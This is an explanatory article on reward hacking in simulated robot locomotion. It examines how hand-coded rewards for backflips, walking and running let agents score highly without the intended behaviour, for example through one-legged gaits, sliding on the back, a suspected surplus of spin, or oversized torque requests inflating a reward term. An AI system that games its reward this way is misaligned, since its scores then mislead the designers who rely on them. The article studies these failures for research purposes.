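# High reward without the intended behaviour: hand-coded rewards and real task success in simulated locomotion

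## Rewards, simulated robots and the task the designer has in mind

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In simulated locomotion, the program drives the joints of a virtual robot. A researcher writes the reward as a formula over quantities such as speed, height and joint angle, hoping that a high score will mean good walking, running or jumping, but it does not always. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) used three methods to train a one-legged robot to do backflips. One of their agents earned about six times the reward of another but performed the same number of flips.

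### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. At each short time step, the environment is in some *state*, which for a robot means the positions and velocities of its parts. The agent receives an observation of that state and chooses an *action*. The environment then returns a new observation and a single number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, notes that an observation need not reveal the whole state, although researchers often assume it does. This assumption is nearly true for simulated robots, because the agent reads joint angles and velocities directly from the simulator.

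The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes the reward as a function R(x, u) of the current state x and the current action u. A backflip takes dozens of steps, but this function scores only one step at a time, so it has to rely on momentary signs such as spin and height unless the designer adds some memory of earlier steps.

One attempt, from the starting position to a time limit or a fall, is an *episode*, and a recorded run of a policy in the simulator is a *rollout*. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*:

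G = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ just below 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used γ = 0.995 for their robots, so a reward 138 steps in the future counted about half as much as an immediate one. Later rewards still count enough that a crouch that earns nothing itself may be worth doing for the jump that follows.

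Training is a search for a policy with a high return. The policy is usually a neural network, and its weights start out random, so at first the robot twitches and falls over. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, raises the probability of actions that came before high returns, and repeats this many times. In the simplest version, each update moves the weights in proportion to

average over rollouts of [ G × ∇ log π(actions) ]

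where ∇ log π(actions) is the direction in which the weights must move to make that rollout's actions more likely. Good rollouts pull hard in their own direction and poor ones pull weakly. Both Christiano and colleagues and Gandhi and colleagues trained their robots with a more careful relative of this rule, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy.

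The designer's idea of the task enters this procedure only through R. Some researchers think this is not a limitation in principle. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in the Edinburgh lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some scalar reward. If he is right, a suitable reward for a graceful backflip exists, but the designer still has to find it.

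### MuJoCo and its robots

Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than most laboratories would want to run on a real robot, so researchers train in a physics simulator, usually MuJoCo. According to MuJoCo's *Overview*, the name stands for "multi-joint dynamics with contact". MuJoCo calculates how a jointed body moves under the forces at its joints and from its contacts with the ground, and locomotion depends largely on those contacts. The company Roboti wrote MuJoCo, and Google DeepMind acquired the simulator in October 2021, made it free to use, and published the source code in May 2022. It is still under active development, and MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 3.11.0 to July 27, 2026. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA's *MuJoCo Warp (MJWarp)* is a version for graphics processors that current robot-training toolkits build on.

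The experiments repeatedly use a few standard simulated robots. The open-source library Gymnasium provides them as training environments, each with a default reward for moving forward.

The simplest robot is Gymnasium's *Hopper*, which was used in the backflip experiment. It has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, joined by three hinges, and each action applies a torque at each hinge. The Hopper moves only in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. The agent observes eleven numbers: the height and angle of the torso, the three joint angles, and six velocities. It chooses a new action every 0.008 seconds, so a full episode of 1,000 steps lasts eight seconds, which is also the period over which Gandhi and colleagues counted flips.

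The library's *Walker2D* is a Hopper with a second leg. *Half Cheetah* is a two-dimensional, cat-like runner with one front leg and one back leg. Its motors drive the thighs, shins and feet, while the head is fixed to the torso. *Ant* and *Humanoid* move in three dimensions. *Ant* has four two-part legs and is 75 centimetres tall, and *Humanoid* has arms as well as legs.

| Robot | Space | Body parts | Driven joints | Numbers observed | Full episode | What ends an episode early |
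|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2D | 4 | 3 | 11 | 8 s | Torso height, torso angle or another value out of range |
| Walker | 2D | 7 | 6 | 17 | 8 s | Torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or a tilt of more than 1 radian |
| Half-Cheetah | 2D | 9 | 6 | 17 | 50 s | Nothing |
| Ant | 3D | 9 | 8 | 105 | 50 s | Torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m |
| Humanoid | 3D | 13 | 17 | 348 | 15 s | Torso height outside 1.0–2.0 m |

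The rules for ending an episode affect what the robot learns. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain the reason for them in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research. A robot that walks well for ten seconds, falls, and then thrashes on the floor will collect penalties for wasted energy, which lower the apparent value of the good steps before the fall. Ending the episode at the fall prevents this. Christiano and colleagues found that such rules also give the agent information about the task, even when it can't see the reward. They wanted human feedback to be the only guidance, so they replaced the early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. The standard rule is a bigger problem when the task is a backflip, because the Hopper's torso leaves the permitted range of angles as it turns over, which would end the episode in mid-air. Gymnasium includes a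 setting that turns the rule off.

### Return, count and judgement

How well did a trained robot do? There are at least three answers, and they come from different instruments.

The *proxy return* is the sum of the hand-written reward over an episode. It is a proxy because the reward formula stands in for the behaviour the designer wants, and it is convenient because a computer can easily calculate the reward at every step. *Task success* is a count or a yes-or-no result, such as how many backflips the robot landed or whether it crossed the line. To measure it, someone has to watch the rollout or write a reliable detector. A person's *judgement of how well* the robot did the task covers whatever the count leaves out, such as whether the movement was smooth or resembled a jump.

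Gandhi and colleagues reported both the reward from the backflip formula and the number of flips, which they counted by hand. The reward alone would have made the higher-scoring agent look six times better and would have hidden the mismatch between reward and flips.

A numerical measure of success can also differ from a person's judgement. *ICPL* (2024) describes a method in which a language model writes candidate reward functions and a person picks the most promising behaviours. One task was to make a humanoid jump. Some candidates produced a "leg-lift jump", which got the humanoid off the ground and would probably have won under a minimal measure of jumping. The volunteer instead chose movements that were less successful at first but closer to how people jump, and the resulting humanoid bent its legs and lowered its upper body before take-off. Selecting by the minimal measure tended to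 get stuck at the leg-lift. Because a good formula for jumping was hard to write, the final evaluation was a vote, in which 17 of 20 participants preferred this jump to one from reward functions written without any feedback. The panel was small, and the vote did not measure how strongly participants preferred one jump to the other.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) measured the gap between return and human judgement directly in flying robots, by comparing an annotator's choices in 1,000 pairs of manoeuvres with the scores from a hand-shaped reward. Excluding ties, the two agreed 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The annotator's choices were evidently not just careless and carried information about the task that the reward lacked, because a policy trained on the human preferences flew the manoeuvre, a powerloop, both in simulation and on the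 real robot. The 60.7% figure does not measure how often a second annotator would have agreed with the first.

A designer can also deliberately write a reward that disagrees with a viewer's judgement. The standard robot rewards subtract a little for large torques, which nobody can see in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed those terms before comparing their robots with human preferences because they thought a reward that included them represented a viewer's preferences badly.

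### Low reward, and high reward for the wrong thing

A robot that doesn't do its task may have failed in either of two ways, and the cures are different.

In a *training failure* the agent never earns much reward. The reward formula may be good, but the search did not find the behaviour that scores well. Christiano and colleagues give an example from Enduro, an Atari driving game that rewards overtaking. An agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, so a standard algorithm has trouble learning to overtake. Better exploration, a better algorithm or more computing time may help.

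In a *specification failure*, the agent earns plenty of reward without completing the task because the search successfully optimized the wrong formula. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*, which Dharna and colleagues define as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. They include cases where the reward is reasonable and the loophole lies in the simulator, such as the hide-and-seek agents that removed ramps from a MuJoCo world by pushing them through a wall. More training does not fix these failures, and may give the search more time to find the loophole.

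A training failure can look like reward hacking because it can still earn a fairly high return. The two can be told apart by working out what the intended behaviour would have earned. Gymnasium's Walker receives one point for every step on which it stays upright, so a Walker that stands still for a whole episode collects about 1,000 points. A Walker that stays up and also moves forward at a decent pace earns more under the same formula, so the motionless one is stuck at a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves. If standing still had earned more than walking, the problem would have been a specification failure, which no algorithm could have been expected to fix.

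The backflip result raises a question about how well the reward formula specified the task. The agent trained to optimise the formula scored by far the highest on it, so training succeeded by that measure. However, the other agent did as many flips with a sixth of the reward.

### Dense and sparse rewards

Because formulas over speed and height are so unreliable, a designer might instead reward the task itself, with one point for each backflip landed and nothing for anything else. This is a *sparse* reward, and someone could probably write one for a backflip, but an untrained policy would rarely earn it. Suppose that a robot moving at random lands a flip once in a million episodes. At eight seconds an episode, the first success takes about three months of simulated time on average. Until then, G is zero in every rollout, whether the robot almost flips or lies motionless on the floor, so the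 average in the update rule above is also zero and the policy does not change.

A *dense* reward gives credit at nearly every step for signs of progress such as rotation, height or forward speed. A slightly better twitch then earns slightly more than a slightly worse one, so the search can improve gradually. Human judges can provide the same kind of signal. In Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent that learned from them outperformed one trained on the real score by a standard method. Having a person score every step directly would take far too much human time over thousands of hours of experience, whereas a formula can do it automatically.

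For some tasks, the designer has no exact test of success. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it isn't clear which function. Walking with a natural-looking gait poses the same problem.

Designers therefore write dense proxies, which change what the agent is maximising. Dharna and colleagues warn that rewards added to encourage intermediate progress can alter which behaviour is best overall. Their example is NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect that achievement, but it is so rare that an agent rewarded for it alone has nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold and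 descend. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly instead of heading for the amulet.

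## The backflip experiment: reward earned and flips counted

In June 2017 OpenAI published a dense proxy reward for teaching the Hopper to backflip. The six lines of code appear in a footnote to its blog post *Learning from human preferences*, which is about training agents on human judgements instead of formulas. Two years later, Gandhi and colleagues used a hand-coded backflip reward, very probably this one, to train one agent and to score two others. The sixfold reward gap in their results is hard to interpret without knowing what the formula rewards.

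### What the formula pays for

At each step the robot earns

backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

The post doesn't explain the terms, but the code picks out the Hopper's observations by number, and Gymnasium lists what each number means.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| backroll | Backward rotation speed of the torso, in radians per second | Multiplies the whole bracket |
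| height | Height of the torso, in metres | Adds 0.375 to the bracket at the starting height of 1.25 m |
| vel_act | Torque times rotation speed, summed over the three hinges | Adds between −3 and 3 to the bracket |
| backslide | Backward speed of the torso, in metres per second | Adds between −0.5 and 0.5 to the bracket |

Torque times rotation speed is mechanical power, so vel_act measures how hard the joints are working. It is positive when the motors push the joints the way they are already moving, and negative when the motors brake them. Gymnasium clips reported velocities to between −10 and 10 and defines actions between −1 and 1, which gives the ranges in the table. At the starting height, the bracket is therefore at most 1 + 0.375 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.875.

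Multiplying everything by backroll was a sensible choice. A Hopper that stands still or jumps straight up without rotating earns nothing. If it topples backwards from standing, it earns about 200 points for the quarter turn before the bracket is applied, and if it topples forwards, it loses about as much. An untrained robot falls over constantly, so its first few episodes contain useful information about which way to rotate.

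However, the formula has no term for whether the torso goes all the way round, the foot leaves the ground, or the robot lands on that foot afterwards. The observations include the torso's angle, which would show how far the robot had turned, but the code doesn't use it. The formula can also reward forward rotation, the opposite of a backflip. If the motors brake hard enough, the bracket becomes negative, and since backroll is also negative when the robot rotates forwards, the reward is positive. At standing height this takes a vel_act below about −14, which is within the limits.

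A formula that scores one step at a time also can't distinguish a double backflip from two single ones. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), a Hopper learned to flip twice in each jump with a reward model that takes earlier steps into account. An agent whose learned reward scored each step separately failed to learn the double flip. The paper's explanation is that the reward has to keep track of the number of rotations.

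OpenAI's researchers took two hours to write their backflip reward. The robot learned to flip, but they described the result as "a lot less elegant" than the backflip they got from human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. They published animations of both but didn't report a count of flips or ask independent viewers to vote. In the accompanying paper, Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for behaviours like this one. The hand-written reward is some evidence against that, at least if an inelegant backflip counts.

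### Three agents

Gandhi and colleagues were studying how to teach robots new skills from a single video, not reward hacking, and they included the hand-coded reward as a baseline. Their three agents controlled the same simulated Hopper, but each got its reward from a different source.

The *direct agent* trained on the backflip formula itself, using TRPO.

The *comparison agent* learned from human choices between pairs of short clips, following the method of Christiano and colleagues. The person choosing aimed to get as many backflips as possible into eight seconds. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Gandhi and colleagues collected 350 comparisons, 200 on clips of a robot moving at random and 150 while the agent was training.

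The *video agent* learned to copy a recording. For the recording, Gandhi and colleagues used the direct agent's highest-scoring rollout. A person then watched two clips of about 0.3 seconds each, one from the recording and one showing what the learning agent did at the corresponding moment, and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learned to predict these ratings. It compared images from the recording with the learning robot's joint readings and actions, so the agent itself never had to interpret a picture. The agent's aim was to maximise

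S(v₀, o₀) + S(v₁, o₁) + … + S(vₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)

where vₜ is frame t of the recording, oₜ is the robot's observation and action at that moment, and S is the similarity rating. This agent also received 350 human labels, with the same split between random movement and training.

The similarity network was not very accurate, but the reward it produced was good enough to teach the robot to flip. Gandhi and colleagues first tested several versions on 400 rated pairs of clips, and the version they chose predicted the exact rating for about 42% of the test pairs. Only 3.56% of predictions were wrong by the full four points. Most of the ratings were 1, because a robot moving at random rarely looks like it is doing a backflip, so the network had few examples of the high ratings an agent needs to learn the flip. Training on equal numbers of each rating and adding a layer to the network improved its predictions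 of high ratings.

Gandhi and colleagues then scored all three agents with the backflip formula. The first three columns of results in the table below are theirs. The other columns show each agent's return divided by its number of flips, and its return divided by the amount that the same number of full turns would earn from rotation alone.

| Agent | Human labels | Return | Flips | Return per flip | Return ÷ pay for rotation alone |
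|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 19,859.81 | 2 | 9,930 | 12.6 |
| Comparison | 350 | 2,064.27 | 1 | 2,064 | 2.6 |
| Video | 350 | 3,365.18 | 2 | 1,683 | 2.1 |

The direct agent earned 5.9 times as much reward as the video agent for the same number of flips. Gandhi and colleagues point out that it was always likely to score highest, since it was the only agent optimising the formula. But they also describe the formula as giving more reward for more backflips, and here the reward was more than 16,000 points higher with no extra flips.

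No agent earned more than one that did more flips. The agent with one flip earned the least, and of the comparison agent and the video agent, the one with more flips had the higher return. But an increase of 1,300 points came with one more flip and a further increase of 16,500 came with no additional flips, so the size of a return is a poor guide to how many flips the robot did.

### What a full turn is worth

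OpenAI's formula makes it possible to work out roughly how much a flip should earn. In one step of 0.008 seconds, a torso rotating at b radians per second turns through 0.008 × b radians. A full turn is 2π radians, so over the whole turn

sum of backroll = 2π ÷ 0.008 ≈ 785

A full turn earns about 785 points at any speed up to 10 radians per second, because a slower turn earns less per step but takes more steps. Gymnasium clips speeds above that limit, so a faster turn earns less. Two full turns earn at most about 1,571 points before the bracket multiplies them.

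To account for the whole return, the bracket would have to average 2.6 for the comparison agent and 2.1 for the video agent. Both values are quite possible, because a robot at standing height already gets 1.375 from the constant and the height term, and some hard work by the joints or an uncounted partial turn could supply the rest.

The direct agent's figure of 12.6 is not possible on the same assumptions, because the bracket cannot exceed 5.1 even with the torso two metres up. Two flips with every motor at full power, every joint at top speed and the robot flying backwards at 10 metres per second would earn only about 8,000 points, while the direct agent earned almost 20,000. Earning that much with the bracket at its maximum would take about five full turns' worth of torso rotation. The real number would be higher, because joints soon reach the end of their range and have to slow down and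 reverse.

Fast rotation can't explain the return by itself either. Backroll is limited to 10, so alone it could add at most 10,000 points over a thousand steps, and the bracket must have averaged about 2 or more. To take an arbitrary example, a robot could reach the direct agent's score by rotating backwards at 8 radians per second for the whole episode with an average bracket of 2.5. It would complete about ten turns in eight seconds, far more than two flips.

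So if the formula and the limits are right, the direct agent's torso rotated a good deal more than its two counted flips required.

### Where the rest of the reward could have come from

Gandhi and colleagues report only the total reward, not the amount from each term, so the source of the surplus is unknown. Joint power probably supplied some of it, but the arithmetic shows that joint power within the limits can't account for all of it.

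The robot could have rotated in ways that would not count as flips. Gandhi and colleagues must have turned off or loosened Gymnasium's default limit on the torso's angle, which is only about 11 degrees either way. If a fall no longer ended the episode, a robot that crashed after its second flip could have kept earning reward for the rest of the eight seconds. It might have spun on the ground, made repeated half-turns, or rocked back and forth with more power on the backward swing.

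*Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares three rewards for teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a front flip. The robot is from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). One reward was based on the rotation speed of the robot's base, which is its thigh. The agent earned this reward without flipping, by folding and straightening its knee very quickly. The thigh reached 8.7 radians per second, but the robot never took off, and its body as a whole did not rotate. The thigh and lower leg turned in opposite directions, so their angular momenta cancelled out.

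Kang and colleagues also tried rewarding the angular momentum of the whole body. This got the robot off the ground, but it kept its leg extended and turned too slowly to complete the flip. What worked was to reward the rotation speed of the whole body,

ω = L ÷ I

where L is the angular momentum and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly a body resists being rotated. Folding the leg makes I smaller. With this reward the robot learned to push off with its leg extended and then fold its knee in the air, which increased its rotation speed from 7.4 to 10.6 radians per second. It completed the flip in simulation, and later on the real machine.

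Backroll, like the reward that failed at KAIST, measures the spin of a single body part, but it worked better on the Hopper, which did flip. One likely reason is that Kang and colleagues rewarded rotation only during a window of about half a second when the robot was supposed to be in the air, so the robot could collect the reward with a well-timed kick of the knee. OpenAI's formula applies throughout the episode, so the robot normally loses what it earned if its torso swings forward again. Kang and colleagues' result shows that an agent can find a large reward for spin without taking off, but it doesn't establish what Gandhi and colleagues' agent did.

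The reward could also rise without any extra rotation, because the vel_act term uses the action that the agent requests, which may be larger than the torque the robot applies. Agents trained with TRPO usually draw their actions from a bell curve, which has no upper limit. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.clip_action* contains optional code that trims these requests. In its Hopper example, a request for 5, −2 and 0 becomes 1, −1 and 0 before the robot carries it out. MuJoCo has a similar setting. When it is on, the simulator automatically clamps the control input to its permitted range, according to Debian's *MjActuator.cs*, a source file for controlling MuJoCo's motors.

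Trimming protects the robot, but it may not limit the reward. If the reward is calculated from the original request, vel_act uses the 5 instead of the 1. The agent could then increase its reward by requesting torque that the motors can't deliver, without moving any differently. Two flips could earn 19,860 points if the agent requested nearly four times the limit while the joints moved at top speed, or even more than that while they moved more slowly. This would be a clear case of reward hacking. Gandhi and colleagues don't say whether they trimmed the actions before calculating the reward.

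Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of the direct agent with the video agent offers some evidence, but it isn't decisive. The video agent was copying the direct agent's best rollout, and they judged that it had succeeded. If the direct agent had spent several seconds spinning on the ground, a good copy would presumably have done the same and earned much of the same reward. The copy would not have reproduced oversized torque requests, because they can't be seen in a video.

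However, the copy wasn't exact. Gandhi and colleagues plotted the difference between the two robots' states over time and found that the copy tended to diverge when the original made several rapid movements in succession. It began to drift at around frame 90, the difference spiked at around frame 110, and by frame 120 the two robots were in similar positions again. Backroll and vel_act are likely to be largest during rapid movements, so the video agent could have reproduced the flips but missed some of the moments between them that earned the most reward.

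This assumes that Gandhi and colleagues used the formula OpenAI published in its blog post. They don't print their formula, and they credit it to Christiano and colleagues, whose paper doesn't contain one. The blog post is the obvious source, because it includes a formula and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were authors of both the post and the paper. The returns of the comparison agent and the video agent are also about the size this formula would give. If Gandhi and colleagues changed the coefficients or the time step, the figure of 12.6 would be wrong, but the sixfold gap would remain because they scored all the agents with the same function.

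The direct agent did learn to do backflips, so if this was reward hacking, it was a milder case than an agent that earns a high score without ever attempting the task. If most of its reward came from thrashing on the ground or requesting impossible amounts of torque, that part of its behaviour was reward hacking, even though the rest was useful. If the robot did more full turns than the two that were counted, the problem lies partly in the count. The published numbers don't show which of these happened.

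### How reliable the comparison is

The comparison uses three rollouts. For each method, Gandhi and colleagues report the highest backflip reward and the number of flips in that rollout. They give no averages and don't indicate how much the results varied between rollouts or training runs.

Choosing the highest-scoring rollout may also have exaggerated the gap. If the direct agent earned reward from both flips and other movements, its highest-scoring rollout will tend to contain an unusually large amount of whatever earns the most reward, which may not be flips. The same agent might have done three flips in another rollout and earned less. An average over many rollouts would show whether the mismatch was typical.

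The counts are so small that one flip more or less would change the result. If the direct agent had landed three, it would have done more flips than either of the others, although its reward per flip would still be about four times the video agent's. Gandhi and colleagues counted the flips manually and don't say what qualified as one. They might have required the robot to leave the ground, turn over completely and land on its foot, or they might have accepted a full turn that ended in a crash. The criterion matters most for the direct agent, which, judging by the arithmetic, may have turned over more than twice. The torso angles from the same rollout would have shown the net rotation and at least narrowed down the explanations.

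The direct agent and the video agent both did two flips, but these results weren't independent. The video agent's target was a recording of the direct agent doing two flips. A perfect copy would also do two, and the similarity rating didn't reward a third. The equal counts therefore mainly show that the imitation worked. The video agent also relied indirectly on the hand-coded reward, which had produced the recording.

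Gandhi and colleagues ran another experiment that avoided this problem. They used a six-second YouTube video of a person doing a backflip, and collected 200 similarity ratings before training and 165 during it. A person and the one-legged Hopper robot move very differently, so the rater had to decide which positions corresponded. The Hopper still learned a backflip. This is better evidence that people can teach the task without a hand-coded reward, but the paper reports neither a return nor a flip count, so the experiment doesn't help explain the gap.

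The comparison agent's single flip is weak evidence against learning from human comparisons, because the agent had 350 labels, which may have been too few for the 2017 method. OpenAI's backflipping Hopper had about 900. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface for comparing groups of clips, through which a Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. The agent in *Preference Transformer* learned its double backflip from only 300 labels, but it had a different kind of reward model. Gandhi and colleagues describe their method as significantly better than learning from preferences, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one extra flip and a somewhat higher return.

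They report no count of successes for their last experiment, on hopping. They adapted the similarity network from the backflip experiment to a recording of a hopping robot, using 55 new ratings. Reusing the network increased the hopping reward. The resulting agent earned 767.16, compared with 433.28 for an agent whose network had learned from the new ratings alone. An agent trained directly on the hopping reward earned 1,006.89.

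The robots' behaviour is harder to determine. Gandhi and colleagues publish still images in which the copy and the original look quite similar, but they don't define the hopping reward. If it was Gymnasium's default, it had the same weakness as the Walker's reward, and a robot could score about 1,007 by standing almost still for eight seconds. It could also reach that score by hopping forwards at two metres per second for less than three seconds and then falling over.

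## Walking and running rewards that a wrong gait can satisfy

A robot can collect one reward meant for hopping by standing almost still, and this kind of flaw is typical of rewards for simulated walking and running. Many experiments use rewards from one of two collections of benchmark tasks, Gymnasium and the *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018). Both reward a robot mainly for the speed, height and angle of its torso, with no term for how its legs should move. Robots trained on such rewards have learned to reach the maximum score on one leg or to push themselves along on their backs.

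### The standard formulas

Gymnasium's reward for the Walker at each step is

healthy bonus + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared actions)

The Walker earns a healthy bonus of one point at every step for staying upright. It also earns points equal to its forward speed in metres per second, so at 2 m/s it earns about three points a step in total. The last term is an action penalty, which discourages large torques. With six motors and actions between −1 and 1, the penalty never exceeds 0.006 points a step.

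The action penalty is the only term that depends directly on what the legs do, and it applies equally to both legs. Because the actions are squared, the penalty is slightly smaller when the legs share the work. If a one-legged gait needs full torque from three motors and a two-legged gait needs half the torque from all six, the penalty is 0.003 points a step for the one-legged gait and 0.0015 for the two-legged gait. A one-legged Walker could make up the difference by moving 1.5 millimetres per second faster.

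The other robots use variants of this formula. In Gymnasium, Half-Cheetah's reward is its forward speed minus an action penalty with a weight of 0.1, with no healthy bonus. The Ant has a larger action penalty, with a weight of 0.5, and a small penalty for hard contacts. It also gets a healthy bonus, but Gymnasium checks only that the torso's height is in range and that the simulator's numbers are finite, so an Ant that learned to move upside down within that range would count as healthy.

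The Control Suite also runs in MuJoCo and has its own versions of these robots. Its designers wanted scores that were easy to interpret and to combine across tasks, so each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a perfect 1,000-step episode earns 1,000. Most of the rewards come from a function called *tolerance*, which returns 1 while a measurement is inside the desired range and falls towards 0 as the measurement moves away (*dm_control*, 2020). The task's designer then averages or multiplies the results.

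ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* contains an example adapted from the suite's humanoid. If u is the cosine of the torso's tilt, the score for being upright is

1 when u is at least 0.9, and 1 − (0.9 − u) ÷ 1.9 otherwise

The humanoid can lean by up to 26 degrees without lowering its score for being upright. It still scores 0.53 with its torso horizontal, and scores zero only when upside down. A separate score for head height, which fades over a quarter of the standing height, does more to keep the humanoid standing.

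The suite's Walker has similar reward terms. According to *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), the standing task rewards an upright torso and a minimum torso height, and the walking and running tasks add a minimum forward speed. Full credit for speed starts at 1 m/s for walking and 8 m/s for running. The Cheetah's reward depends on speed alone.

| Task | Credit for speed | Credit for posture | Most a step can earn |
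|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium Walker | 1 point per m/s | 1 point while torso height and angle are in range | No ceiling |
| Gymnasium Half-Cheetah | 1 point per m/s | None | No ceiling |
| Gymnasium Ant | 1 point per m/s | 1 point while torso height is in range | No ceiling |
| Control Suite Walker, walking | Full credit from 1 m/s | Torso height and uprightness | 1 |
| Control Suite Cheetah, running | Proportional to speed up to 10 m/s | None | 1 |

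A task written as a list of tests can still leave the gait unspecified. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025), a running Walker passes if the cosine of its torso angle stays above 0.9, its torso stays at least 1.2 metres high, and its average speed is at least 8 m/s. These tests don't cover how the legs move, so a Walker that met all three on one leg would pass.

Researchers still use the suite's walking and running tasks as benchmarks, including in *TwinJEPA* (2026), which describes the Walker as needing stable posture and coordinated movement. A high score is good evidence of stable posture, because the reward measures it, but weaker evidence of coordination between the two legs.

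### A one-legged walk and a twisted waist

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained the suite's Walker on its standard reward. It learned to walk using only one leg and still achieved the maximum score.

More training would not have helped, because the reward was misspecified. A robot that already earned the full point at every step could not score higher by walking on two legs. The reward favoured neither gait, so the one that emerged presumably depended on chance factors in training, such as the initial weights.

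This kind of tie is less likely under Gymnasium's formula, which has no ceiling on speed. If two legs are faster than one, the two-legged gait earns more, and a Walker that limps is stuck at a local optimum. In versions 2 to 4, though, the limp may have had a different cause. According to Gymnasium, the Walker's left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, so favouring the left foot, which had better grip, could have been a sensible response to a fault in the model. Version 5 set both values to 1.9.

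Lee and colleagues fixed the gait with PEBBLE, their method for learning from human comparisons. They compared one-second clips themselves and limited the human time to an hour per experiment. After 200 comparisons, the Walker used both legs and moved in what they describe as a more natural, human-like way.

The paper shows five frames of each gait but doesn't report how many training runs ended on one leg, or how the two-legged Walker scored on the original reward. The experiment therefore establishes that a one-legged gait can earn the maximum score and that people can train a Walker to use both legs, but not how often the problem occurs. The human teachers also knew which fault they wanted to correct.

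A designer could instead have added a reward term for the idle leg, but only after noticing it. People watching clips can object to a visible fault they had not anticipated. A hand-coded reward needs a separate term for each possible fault, and a humanoid has many more joints than a Walker.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid trained with a reward that left out one joint. The policy controls five joints in each leg and one that twists the waist. The original settings penalised waist movement, but they came from a robot that turns by rotating its hips. Bora's robot has no hip-rotation joint, so Bora removed the penalty for training on rough terrain. The waist then twisted to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step.

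Let q be the angle of a joint that has no term of its own in the reward, and let g(q) be the total indirect effect of that angle on the reward, for example through slightly easier balance. If g rises steadily as the joint turns one way, the reward is highest at the joint's limit in that direction, however small the effect is. At 0.2 points per radian, a 45-degree turn adds only 0.16 points a step, but the optimum is still at the limit because nothing in the reward opposes the turn.

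A penalty of μ × (q − q₀)², where q₀ is the resting angle, changes this. The best angle is now where the penalty's slope matches that of g:

q − q₀ = g′ ÷ 2μ

With μ = 0.5 and the same side effect, the waist would settle 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from the centre. It would reach the limit only if the side effect were about four times as strong.

The usual training statistics would not have revealed the twisted waist. The twisted policy earned an average reward of 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected policy, and fell in 2.8% of episodes instead of 5.3%. The rewards may not be strictly comparable, because the correction added a new term. The difference in falls is harder to dismiss, although all of Bora's results come from a single training seed. The twist may have made the robot steadier, but the corrected policy also had more to do.

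Bora corrected this by giving the robot a target waist angle and a reward that increases as the waist gets closer to it, rather than by restoring the penalty. The target is zero half the time and otherwise up to 0.7 radians (40 degrees) in either direction. By the end of each later training stage, the average error was less than four degrees. When told to twist to 34 degrees, the robot held its torso between 28 and 36 degrees.

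### Speed without posture

The Half-Cheetah's reward doesn't depend on which way up the robot is, and falling over doesn't end the episode. A robot on its back therefore keeps earning reward as long as it moves forward.

Irpan's blog post *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) gives an early example, a Half-Cheetah that learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that the robot, while moving at random, found that falling forwards earned more reward than standing still. It would then have learned to fall forwards consistently, and discovered that one large burst of force would flip it over and earn slightly more. From there it could learn either to get up and run or to push itself along on its back, which was probably easier.

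Irpan doesn't count this as reward hacking, a term he reserves for clever solutions that earn more than the designer's intended answer. He thinks poor local optima are far more common, and this behaviour fits that definition well. A robot that has started sliding on its back earns something at every step. To switch to running, it would have to stop, turn over and find its balance, and most clumsy attempts would earn less than continuing to slide. The formula still ranked the two behaviours correctly, because a good run would eventually earn much more.

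The reward formula still contributed to the outcome, because it rewarded each stage of the fall and had no penalty for being upside down. With a posture term, the first forward falls would have earned less reward, and the robot might never have reached the point where sliding was the easy option. Whether to blame the reward or the search depends partly on which one the researcher can change.

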